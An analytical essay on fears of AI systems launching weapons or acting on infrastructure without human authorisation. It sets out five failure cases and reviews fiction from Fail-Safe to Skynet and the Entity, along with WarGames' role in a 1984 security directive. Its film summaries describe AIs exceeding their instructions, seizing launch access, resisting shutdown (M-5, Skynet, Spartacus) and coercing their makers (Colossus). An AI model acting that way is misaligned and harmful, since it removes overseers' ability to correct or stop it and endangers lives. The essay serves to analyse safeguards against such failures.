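# AI acting without human authorisation over weapons and infrastructure, in fiction and in fact

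## What is feared, and the distinctions needed to discuss it

People fear that a capable AI system connected to weapons, satellites or a power grid would act on its own conclusions without a human order. The standard example is nuclear. Satellites detect what look like the heat plumes of missiles. Warning software classifies the signals as an attack, other software selects a reply, and a few minutes later missiles leave their silos without an order from any president or general. Most people know some version of this from films featuring machines such as Skynet or WOPR.

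This brief version of the story leaves out nearly everything that bears on how likely it is and what would prevent it. A government may have approved such a launch years earlier, or the attack may have been imaginary. The software may have had a working connection to the missiles, or it may have broken into one. An officer may have pressed a button after glancing at a recommendation on a screen. These are different failures with different remedies, and evidence that one of them happens is often poor evidence for another.

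### Who authorises what

Authorisation is a decision, by a person entitled to make it, that a particular action or a defined class of actions may go ahead. Who is entitled depends on the system. In India, only the political council of the Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025). On a power grid, the person entitled to authorise an action might be the shift supervisor in a control room.

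The words "a defined class of actions" allow people to authorise things ahead of time. Delegated authority is permission that people give in advance for a machine to act when set conditions are met, without a fresh human order. So a launch may still be authorised even if nobody orders it at the time. An unauthorised action, in the strict sense, is one that no entitled person ordered, approved in advance or would recognise as within the system's instructions.

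"Would recognise" is the weak part of that definition, because instructions never cover everything and people can disagree afterwards about whether an act fell within them. A grid operator who tells an AI system to prevent a blackout by any means may have authorised more than he meant to.

### What "connected to" means

In nuclear weapons, an AI system would connect to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The term has no fixed scope. Su and colleagues note that Chinese usage refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. A headline about "AI in NC3" could therefore refer to a program that predicts when a radar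 component will fail, or to one that helps choose targets.

The kind of connection matters more, and there are three kinds. A system with read access receives data, such as satellite images or the state of each circuit breaker, but cannot change anything. A system with advisory output sends its results to a person, who decides what to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile warning as working this way, with rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the detection to human operators for validation. A system with command access operates the equipment directly, for example by opening the breaker, turning the satellite or firing the weapon.

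Only command access allows a launch without human involvement. But the three kinds of access can overlap. Read access to a network that also carries commands may amount to command access for a system that can exploit a flaw in that network. It is therefore useful to establish what a system can actually reach, whatever its designers intended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "action space", which consists of the tools a system has, the permissions it holds and the other systems it can communicate with.

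The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, draws slightly different distinctions. It lists criticality (how important the process is, with energy grids among the examples), access (the channels through which a system can affect the world) and permissions (the specific actions it may take). Permissions in this technical sense are easy to confuse with authorisation. A software account may have permission to open every breaker in a region although a manager approved work on only one.

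Language models also need to be distinguished from AI agents. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that by itself only produces text in response to prompts. It becomes an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with little human involvement, when developers add software that turns its output into actions, feeds the results back and lets it choose the next step.

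*Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person's involvement, and capability is how well it performs. Either can be high when the other is low. A relay that trips a power line when the current runs too high has total autonomy and almost no capability, while a very capable agent may have to wait for approval at every step. The fear is about systems that are highly autonomous, highly capable and have command access.

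### Five ways the missiles could leave

In one version of the launch, the government had long ago approved a rule that the machine should launch if sensors register nuclear explosions on home soil and nobody in the capital answers. Both conditions are met, and the machine launches. This is **delegated authority**. The rule may be a terrible one, but then the people who adopted it are to blame. Autonomous weapons mostly belong in this category too, because a person activates them. The US Defense Department's directive on them, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service (2026), covers weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator.

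A system may also act on a **false input**, such as a report of an attack that isn't happening. In 1983 a malfunction in Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, produced a false indication of incoming American missiles. People had to decide on any response, and no missile was launched. Su and colleagues cite the episode as a warning about immature systems. The problem in such a case is wrong information, not a lack of permission, so it can combine with any of the other cases. It is most dangerous combined with delegated authority, because nobody is left to doubt the alarm. But a false alarm is weak evidence that a machine would go beyond its instructions, since Oko was doing its job of reporting attacks, though it did so wrongly.

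The next version needs a more capable system. Its task is to keep the missile force from being destroyed on the ground, and it has command access so that it can ready the missiles for flight. It launches them, which satisfies the goal as written because missiles in flight can't be destroyed on the ground. Nobody with the authority to approve the launch did so or would have. The system has **exceeded its instructions** through a connection its operators had given it.

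In a **takeover**, the system acquires command access it was not given. For example, a system with only read access to satellite data finds a password or a software flaw, gets onto the launch network and sends a command. To do this, it has to get past defences that people built to keep out human intruders. Arguments about a system's motives apply to both takeovers and exceeded instructions, but a takeover also depends on the system's skill at breaking in and on how well the owners have protected the target.

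In the last version, a president receives a message that an attack is under way, with a recommended reply and a few minutes to choose. He approves the reply. Formally a human made the decision, but he may only have **ratified the machine's advice**. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes to AI. Labelling data is very different from answering a missile warning, and the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel, so no number from that study applies to a command post. The finding about effort is still worrying, because a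 leader with minutes to decide can put very little effort into checking.

| Case | Cause | Safeguard that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | People approved the action in advance and the set conditions came true | Narrower conditions, or a fresh human order every time |
| False input | A sensor, data link or program reports something untrue | Independent sensors, and time for people to compare them |
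| Exceeded instructions | The system uses its command access for something outside its task | Command access no wider than the task, and a compulsory stop before irreversible steps |
| Takeover | The system gains command access that nobody gave it | Separate networks, and locks whose keys lie outside its reach |
| Ratified advice | A person approves without real checking | More time, information from other sources, and real freedom to refuse |

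Strictly speaking, only exceeded instructions and takeover are unauthorised actions by a machine. The table also shows why it is risky to infer general safety from one safeguard. A coded lock on a warhead may stop a takeover, but it will not stop someone who has the code and believes a false alarm. A rule that a human must approve every launch removes delegated authority but still leaves a government exposed to ratified advice.

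Some dangers fall outside all five. An intruder or a disloyal insider could tell an AI system to attack. Bengio and colleagues include such deliberate direction among the ways an AI system might come to undermine human control. In that case the system is following the wrong person's orders, and the remedy is to control who can give it orders.

### In the loop and on the loop

Governments usually respond to the fear by promising to keep a "human in the loop". This ordinarily means that a person must approve each action before the machine carries it out. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene.

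American weapons policy uses "human in the loop" more loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020), a human-in-the-loop weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, so the operator may have no further control over them. Su and colleagues relay an objection that the phrase is misleading because it suggests constant human interaction from launch to impact, which technical limits make nearly impossible.

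A third meaning appears in the revised US doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg reviewed for a June 2026 report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine uses "human in the loop" for systems in which a human *initiates* actions, and it envisions later systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The doctrine and the official's statement can both be true, depending on which decisions count as critical. Su and colleagues find that states have not settled what either phrase means for nuclear weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, makes the same complaint about the term "autonomous weapons".

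The two arrangements also fail differently. Approval in the loop fails when agents carry out long chains of actions, because people cannot approve every one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this limit and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Supervision on the loop fails when agents act faster than people can follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work on such agents, or on agents that do things nobody can undo.

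A nuclear launch is one of the easiest actions to require human approval for, because it is a rare, single, irreversible step. Requiring approval is much harder when an agent balances a power grid with thousands of small commands a day. The most that operators can manage there may be a person on the loop, who monitors the agent and can intervene.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the broadest and most loosely used of these terms. At its simplest, it means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues limit it to cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it is narrow, and keeps the term for catastrophic or existential risks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), by contrast,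 treats loss of control as a matter of degree and observes that a chatbot which gets around one of its own safety rules is technically an instance of it. The narrow definition is better for weapons and infrastructure, if only because the broad one would count a chatbot's minor misbehaviour and the capture of a missile force in the same statistics.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system works to undermine human oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. A takeover that its victims cannot reverse is an active loss. Passive loss is more like people across an institution repeatedly approving an AI's advice, and every decision may carry a valid signature. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that disruption alone can make people lose control without any machine gaining it. If an AI system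 wrecked the communications of a power grid or an army, for example, neither people nor the AI system would be in charge.

Unauthorised action and loss of control can therefore each occur without the other. If an agent opens the wrong breaker and its operator shuts the agent off a moment later, it has acted without authorisation but stayed under human control. The distinction is reassuring for most equipment, since people can reverse the action, as they can by closing the breaker. It is much less reassuring for missiles. According to Bengio and colleagues, an active loss of control would require an AI system to hide its behaviour from its overseers, carry out long plans and fend off attempts to regain control. A launch requires only one command that gets through, so a system could start a war by exceeding its instructions once, even if it shut down when told to a second later.

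## How fiction has told the story

A story about a machine that starts a war can work as a thought experiment. For the machine to launch a missile, the writer has to decide who gave it its power, what it is connected to, why it acts and which safeguard fails. Readers can then check whether those details could plausibly lead to a launch. The story is not evidence that such a thing has happened or will happen, because the writer decides the outcome.

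In most of the famous stories about machines controlling a nuclear arsenal, people hand it over for reasons that seem sensible to them at the time. In the earliest ones, the machinery has no intentions at all. Few follow the plot in which machines take the arsenal from their makers, which *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls a "tired trope".

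### Bombers nobody can call back

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler published the novel *Fail-Safe* in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Sidney Lumet filmed it in 1964. In the story, when an alert sounds, American bombers fly to fixed points outside Soviet territory and wait. They may go on to their targets only if a "fail-safe box" on board receives an attack code. An off-course airliner causes a routine alert, and headquarters soon recalls the bombers, but an unnoticed electronic fault has sent the attack code to one group of six. Their commander, Colonel Grady, tries to check the order by radio, as the rules require, but Soviet jamming blocks the call and he concludes that war has begun.

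The President eventually reaches Grady by radio and tells him there is no war. Grady ignores him because he was trained to treat any late recall as a Soviet trick. His bomber gets through and destroys Moscow. The President orders an American general to destroy New York, to show that the attack was an accident and prevent a full war.

In *Fail-Safe*, where no machine reasons, a false attack code reaches bomber crews who already have permission to attack when it arrives. A rule meant to stop them from obeying fake recall orders also stops them from obeying the real one.

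Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is a comedy with a similar plot, but its first failure is human. General Jack D. Ripper, who has gone mad, sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. He uses "Plan R", which lets a senior officer retaliate if an enemy strike has killed everyone above him, although no strike has happened. His planes accept only radio messages that begin with a code known to him alone. A British officer works out the code, and the Air Force recalls all the planes except one, whose radio was damaged by a Soviet missile.

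That plane's bomb sets off the Soviet doomsday machine, a set of buried cobalt bombs that explode automatically after any nuclear attack on the country or any attempt to disarm them. Soviet leaders built it to do this and left themselves no way to change their minds, so they delegated their authority completely. *‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020), an article on nuclear automation, puts the film first among stories in which machines acquire the capacity to launch nuclear weapons on their own, but this machine was given that capacity by design. It also fails to deter an attack, because the Soviet premier was waiting until the following week to announce it.

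### Colossus

D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, published *Colossus* in 1966, and Joseph Sargent filmed it in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In both, the American president gives a computer complete and irreversible control of the country's nuclear weapons, on the theory that an unemotional, logical machine will keep the peace better than people do. In the novel he is glad to be rid of the burden. The designer, Charles Forbin, has doubts, but he has also made the machine very hard to interfere with. In the film it sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat, so that no enemy can get at it.

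Colossus has command access from the start. It soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree. In the novel, Forbin thinks the request fits the machine's defensive task; in the film, the President hopes to learn what Guardian can do. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics beyond any human, and soon exchange material too fast or too strange for their makers to follow. Both leaders fear that the machines will reveal military secrets, so they cut the link.

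The leaders succeed in cutting the link between Colossus and Guardian. The computers demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The leaders then give in. In the film, Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile in time, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands.

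The engineers could switch off the link between Colossus and Guardian, but this made no difference because Colossus could punish them for doing it. Colossus goes on to rule by the same kind of threat. It controls missiles and, before long, cameras and microphones, and it forces people to do the physical work it can't do itself. When it decides that Guardian's designer is no longer needed, Soviet agents kill him to save Moscow.

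Forbin then realises that technicians can secretly disable the missiles during routine maintenance. In the film, the two governments begin replacing the detonation triggers with fakes, and Forbin's team celebrates when Colossus seems not to notice. Colossus has noticed, however, and detonates two missiles as a lesson, killing thousands. In the novel, it explodes a tampered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. Colossus then promises humanity peace and plenty under its rule and tells Forbin that people will come to love it. Forbin answers "Never!" in the film, while the novel ends with the word "Never?"

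Colossus was built to prevent war, and it does prevent war between the superpowers, by ruling both of them. Its makers would recognise that goal, but not the decision to fire on a foreign oil field to win an argument about a data link, so it is fair to call that action unauthorised. The case is not clear-cut, though, because a government that gives a machine irreversible control of its weapons has very little standing to say which uses it meant to exclude, and Forbin can say what he intended but cannot enforce it.

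### A starship and a space station

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), Starfleet, the series' space navy, orders Captain Kirk to test a new computer called M-5 by letting it run his ship with a crew of twenty. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, wants to spare people from dying in space. M-5 does well in a first drill, then destroys an unmanned freighter that poses no threat. When the crew try to disconnect it, it protects itself with a force field, and a crewman dies when M-5 draws power straight from the engines. In the main exercise it fires at full strength on ships whose crews expect a mock battle, killing everyone aboard one of them.

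Daystrom has modelled the M-5 computer on his own mind, and it reasons that it must survive because it exists to protect people. It goes beyond its task and causes deaths, and Kirk argues it into seeing that it has committed murder. It accepts the penalty and shuts down, leaving the ship open to attack by the rest of the fleet. Kirk keeps his shields down and gambles that the fleet's commander will hold his fire. The last safeguard is the commander, who has permission to shoot but decides not to.

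In Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), people take the danger seriously before it arrives. By the mid-twenty-first century, a computer network called TITAN runs much of the world's affairs. Given a demolition job, it finds a logical solution that nearly kills people. Nobody had told it to avoid such a solution, because nobody thought they needed to. Hogan illustrates the problem with Hector, a prototype program that has to learn to fry an egg without any of the unspoken limits a person would bring to the task.

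The scientist Raymond Dyer proposes to give the network common sense, which would make it much more independent. Before anyone connects such a system to the world, his team installs one called Spartacus on a space station and deliberately gives it a strong survival instinct. They then attack it in stages to find out whether people can still shut it down. Hogan gives the team a nuclear charge to destroy the whole station if Spartacus gets out of hand. Spartacus uses its repair drones to defend itself and fights much better than the planners expected. The fighting ends when it comes to regard humans as fellow intelligences, and the officers hold off detonating the charge.

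Hogan adds two ideas that are missing from the earlier works. The first is that a computer can endanger people without hating them or even knowing they exist, if it discovers by trial that a harmful action serves its goal. The second is the isolated test, in which engineers look for the machine's worst behaviour in a place where they can still destroy it. His happy ending is less instructive because it depends on Spartacus changing its mind.

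### WarGames

In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), many of the officers who staff American missile silos refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill meant to test whether they would obey. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, concludes that the silos should work without the officers. The government gives launch control to WOPR, a computer that runs war simulations all day and learns from them. McKittrick treats the officers' hesitation only as a fault, although it was also a safeguard.

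David Lightman, a teenage hacker in Seattle, dials telephone numbers in search of a computer-games company and reaches WOPR without knowing what it is. Its first programmer, Stephen Falken, left a hidden way in, and the password is the name of his dead son. The screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at the RAND Corporation, whether a military computer could be reached by phone. He assured them that even a secure one might have an outside line so that people could work from home at weekends.

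David picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games and plays the Soviet side. WOPR's simulated attack appears on NORAD's screens, where officers take it for a real one. When David hangs up, WOPR continues, because it is still trying to win the game and can't tell a game from a war. It simulates Soviet bombers and submarines, and the officers raise the alert level in response.

At this stage WOPR hasn't fired anything, but the false information it displays could lead people to do so. When a huge Soviet strike appears on the screens and the generals prepare to retaliate, Falken and David persuade them to wait and see whether anything lands. The bases at the top of the target list report that they are unharmed. The officers now have information that doesn't pass through WOPR, so they can avoid retaliating even though nobody has defeated or corrected it.

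Then the plot changes into a takeover. WOPR has the connection to the missiles but not the launch codes, so it starts guessing them. The operators can't log in to stop it, and they can't disconnect it either, because the silos would treat its loss as a sign of attack and launch. The film makes the lock easy to break. The code on the screen has ten characters, each a letter or digit, and WOPR finds them one at a time. With 36 possibilities for each character, there are about 3.7 quadrillion codes, but a lock that confirms each character separately can be broken in at most 360 tries. An ordinary lock, which reveals only whether the whole code is right, would take far longer to break.

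At the end of *WarGames*, Falken and David set WOPR to play noughts and crosses against itself. It learns that skilled players always draw, simulates every nuclear war it has devised, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up control of the missiles. CSIS contrasts WOPR with Skynet, describing WOPR as the machine that averts disaster. That description fits the last few minutes of the film, but until then WOPR is the cause of the danger.

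*WarGames* is the richest of these works because it combines so many different failures. People remove a human check, a false attack appears, and commanders nearly act on it before the computer, WOPR, tries to launch missiles on its own by guessing the launch codes. Better codes would have prevented only this last failure.

### Skynet, twice

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) is mostly a chase, and it covers the nuclear war in a few lines. A soldier from the future explains that the military built a powerful defence computer, Skynet, connected it to everything and trusted it to run it all. Skynet became intelligent, decided that all people were a threat, and chose extermination in a microsecond. It used the authority the military had given it for something no one would have approved. By the 2020s a human resistance is close to beating the machines, so Skynet sends a killer back to 1984.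 The film doesn't explain what Skynet's task was, what other safeguards existed or how it reached its conclusion, and it includes no human operators at the moment of decision. As a thought experiment it is the least detailed of the older works, though Skynet became the best-known name for the fear.

The first Terminator sequel, released in 1991, gave Skynet a motive. Its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing American missiles at Russia, knowing that Russian retaliation will destroy its enemies in the United States, so it needs to control only one country's arsenal.

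*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) retells Skynet's origin with a different mechanism. Skynet is now software under development for the Air Force. As a computer virus spreads through civilian and military networks, the Pentagon presses Robert Brewster, the general in charge, to connect Skynet to the defence network to remove the virus. He reluctantly agrees. Skynet is itself the virus, so Brewster has authorised the connection on false information and given Skynet the access it sought.

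In Terminator 3, the heroes head for a mountain bunker to blow up Skynet's core, but find only an old fallout shelter. Skynet has no core because it runs on ordinary computers all over the world. The missiles launch while the heroes are underground. The earlier stories all had a place where someone could at least try to shut the machine down.

### Advice, conquest and no machine at all

*Artificial Escalation* (2023) is a short film made for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. It is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time. The AI does not rebel, but a crisis gets out of control and ends in catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’*, an article published with the film, stresses that people take part in the decisions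 throughout but defer to the machine anyway. They give up control in practice while believing that they still have it, which the article describes as a "third way" to lose control, more realistic than rogue AI or malicious use.

In the film, humans approve the AI's advice, so the safeguard that fails is the human in the loop. The Bulletin adds that two such systems might be worse than one, because each reacts to the other, as competing trading programs did in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, and they can drive each other to extremes that neither side tested. The film was made to advocate a ban on this kind of integration, so its plot illustrates the argument but does not test it.

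*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the clearest example of a takeover, because nobody has given its AI any authority over the weapons it seizes. The Entity, a rogue AI that began as sabotage software, breaks into the arsenals of the nuclear powers one after another. It plans to wipe out humanity and survive the war in a secure data vault. Its progress puts the American president under pressure to strike the other nuclear countries before it gains control of her missiles too. She refuses and takes her own arsenal offline, while the hero's team lures the Entity into the vault and traps it on a portable drive. The president's dilemma is more interesting than the Entity's plan, because fear of a takeover almost makes her start the war herself.

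In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), humans make the decisions without advice from AI. A single missile is heading for Chicago. The sensors missed its launch, the interceptors fail to stop it, and officials have less than twenty minutes to work out who fired it. A general urges the president to strike the likely enemies before they can attack again, while others ask him to wait. An officer shows him a book of prepared options, and the film ends before he chooses and before anyone learns what happens to Chicago. Nearly all of the danger remains even though the story has no machine that could act without authorisation. The president has little time and doubtful information, and the same conditions would make a machine's advice hard to refuse.

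### The works by case

Several works contain more than one of the five cases, so the table lists the failure that drives the plot separately from those that contribute to it.

| Case | Drives the plot in | Plays a part in |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | *Dr. Strangelove* (the doomsday machine) | *Fail-Safe* (crews may attack once the code arrives); *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator* (people give a computer launch control) |
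| False input | *Fail-Safe* (a stray attack code); *WarGames* (a simulated attack on real screens) | *Terminator 3* (a virus that hides its origin) |
| Exceeded instructions | *Colossus*; "The Ultimate Computer"; *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*; *The Terminator* | *WarGames* (WOPR plays on after its opponent leaves) |
| Takeover | *Terminator 3*; *The Final Reckoning* | *WarGames* (WOPR guesses the codes); *Colossus* (the merger with Guardian brings Soviet missiles) |
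| Ratified advice | *Artificial Escalation* | *WarGames* (generals prepare to answer the false attack) |
| None of the five | *A House of Dynamite* | |

In the works in the table, the safeguard that fails is often one that people added against an enemy. In *Fail-Safe*, Grady's training protects him from forged recalls. A moat keeps saboteurs away from Colossus, and WOPR's silos launch if it goes silent, so that an attacker gains nothing by destroying it. Each measure makes the weapons harder to stop, for their owners as well as for an enemy. This is the strongest general point in the stories, and it doesn't depend on a machine having a mind, since it applies to Grady's bombers as much as to Colossus.

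### How the plot changed

In the works of the early 1960s, people make the decisions, and the machinery either fails or works as built. From *Colossus* in 1966 to *The Terminator* in 1984, governments give a computer authority that it uses in ways they never wanted. In *Terminator 3* and *The Final Reckoning*, the machine gains access by deception or by breaking in. These ten or so works were chosen for their fame, so they are not a representative sample, and the order is loose. WOPR was already guessing codes in 1983, and the 2023 short film returns to people who trust a machine too much. The trend is still clear enough in the big studio films, and it probably owes something to the spread of computer networks and viruses, which audiences knew from home.

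The human mistake changed along with the plot. The officers in *Fail-Safe* trust their equipment. The presidents and engineers of the middle period trust a machine's judgement more than their own. They say that it doesn't panic or refuse orders, and that it saves lives. In the later takeover stories, almost nobody wanted the machine to have the weapons, so there is less to argue about. The remedy there would be better computer security, whereas in the middle period it would be for people to keep authority over the weapons. That makes the takeover stories less useful for anyone deciding what a machine should be allowed to do.

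The machines' reasons for acting also became vaguer. Colossus's actions more or less follow from its orders. M-5 and Spartacus want to survive because Daystrom copied his own mind into M-5 and Dyer's team gave Spartacus a survival instinct. Skynet becomes self-aware and turns hostile, but self-awareness doesn't explain the hostility. A system could be self-aware and harmless, or dangerous without being aware of anything, as TITAN was in its demolition job.

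### What the stories leave out

Ordinary procedure is the biggest thing these stories leave out, although the older works include more of it than the newer ones. In the film of *Fail-Safe*, unidentified aircraft set off the same alert half a dozen times a month and officers resolve it without trouble, which makes the one exception believable. In *WarGames*, officers call the bases to check whether the attack is real. The later Skynet films show hardly any crews, checklists or second opinions between the machine's decision and the launch, so they don't explain how the machine gets past such checks. Klare, though worried about automation, notes that no American plan he knew of in 2020 resembled WOPR or Skynet.

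These stories almost never deal with maintenance. A missile force needs people to service the weapons, replace parts and keep the power on. D. F. Jones has Forbin base his whole resistance on this need, and Hogan gives Spartacus drones, so both writers saw the problem. Skynet kills most of the people who run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. In the 1984 film it has its own working factories by the time the survivors fight back, but the film doesn't show how it kept running before it had them.

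Partial failure is also rare, at least on the machine's side. *Dr. Strangelove* ends as it does because a recall order reaches every plane but one. Rogue computers, however, tend to have complete control or none. Hardly anyone in these films faces a system that opens half the silos, misreads some of its own sensors, or acts outside its instructions in a small way that an operator soon corrects. Such an event would make a poor film, but engineers could learn a good deal from it, because they could see which safeguard had held and repair the one that hadn't. In most of these stories, the first serious failure leaves no chance for repairs.

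## What the stories did to opinion and policy

*WarGames* is the best-documented case of one of these stories reaching a government. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. He had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, a former press aide, Mark Weinberg, recalls that nobody spoke at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?"

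The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. According to Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, he put down his index cards, described the plot of *WarGames* in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. Some of the lawmakers were hiding smiles. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think."

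On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), on the security of government computers and communications. Kaplan, drawing on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, writes that the question led to the memos and studies that produced the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) counts the film among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

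### Did the film cause the directive?

*The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (White House, 1983) confirms that the Reagans watched "War Games" on 4 June and that Reagan met congressional leaders of both parties on 8 June about the American position in the arms talks. The diary is only a schedule, so it can't confirm what he said to Vessey.

The speed of Vessey's answer suggests that officials were already worried. Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that others could do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Willis Ware, the RAND expert who had advised the screenwriters. Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills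 could get into a shared computer network and roam through its files, and the film brought that warning to the president.

The best evidence against a simple story in which the film led to the directive is a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. It was filed with an early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1983). On it, a CIA official explains that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from a draft that the NSA had prepared. The official doesn't mention the film or the President's question.

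He does mention that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, which "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and that the NSA's role in it was controversial. Computers were added less than three months after Reagan asked his question, so the question may have prompted the change. But the NSA might have added them anyway, since it was drafting a policy that would enlarge its own responsibilities at a time when government offices were buying computers quickly.

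Congress was moving in the same direction. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security and privacy in April 1984, five months before Reagan signed the directive. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive was broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations.

*WarGames* probably helped bring about the directive. It got a president to ask about computer security, and a president's interest can move a project through the bureaucracy faster and further. The claim that there would have been no directive without the film is much weaker. A 1977 policy was due for revision, the NSA had a draft to offer, and Kaplan quotes no memo that ties the working group to the screening. Such a memo from June or July 1983 would strengthen the claim considerably.

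### A directive about intruders

Whatever Reagan's reasons for signing it, NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), deals with interception, "unauthorized electronic access" and other technical spying by foreign nations, terrorists and criminals. Reagan ordered agencies to secure systems that handle classified information and to protect other sensitive government data in proportion to the threat. He made the NSA's director the national manager for the effort. The published text contains no rule on who may fire a missile or on what a computer may do without a person's approval.

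The government deleted one passage from the published text, apparently the directive's paragraph 12. That passage is unlikely to contain such a rule, because paragraph 12 in a declassified draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* sets up a committee to watch for foreigners buying or leasing property from which they could threaten American communications.

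Of the events in the film, the directive addresses only David Lightman's telephone call. It would not have prevented the decision to take officers out of the silos and give launch control to WOPR, or stopped the generals from nearly responding to a simulated attack. Better computer security might also hinder an AI system that tried to break into a launch network, but the directive was meant to counter spies.

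The film's makers intended a different lesson, that humans should stay in the loop on nuclear weapons. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, the commander they met at NORAD, loved this message and told them the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised on the film, claims in the oral history that after Reagan saw it, both superpowers took more of their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. Lewis gives no evidence for this, and nothing in NSDD-145 supports it.

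Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed those views long before. According to The Washington Times (2018), *WarGames* weighed on Reagan, who feared an accidental launch and backed the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield, partly for that reason. But he had announced the shield in March 1983, before the film came out. On nuclear policy, the film seems to have confirmed what he already thought.

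The directive soon raised privacy objections because it gave the NSA, whose job was to spy on foreigners, a role in protecting computers throughout American government and business. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, got a law passed to override it. The film's effect on Congress may have lasted longer. Committees watched clips from it while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. Those provisions, too, punished human intruders, and they led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

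### President Biden and the Entity

A similar story about Camp David appeared forty years later. On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, the Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* there. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes and goes after the world's nuclear arsenals in the sequel. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who had watched the film with Biden, told the agency that if the President hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

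This is weaker evidence than the Reagan episode. Reed was describing a worry that the film increased, and he also mentioned fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The film also had little time to influence the decision to prepare an executive order. It reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July the White House announced that it was already working on the order.

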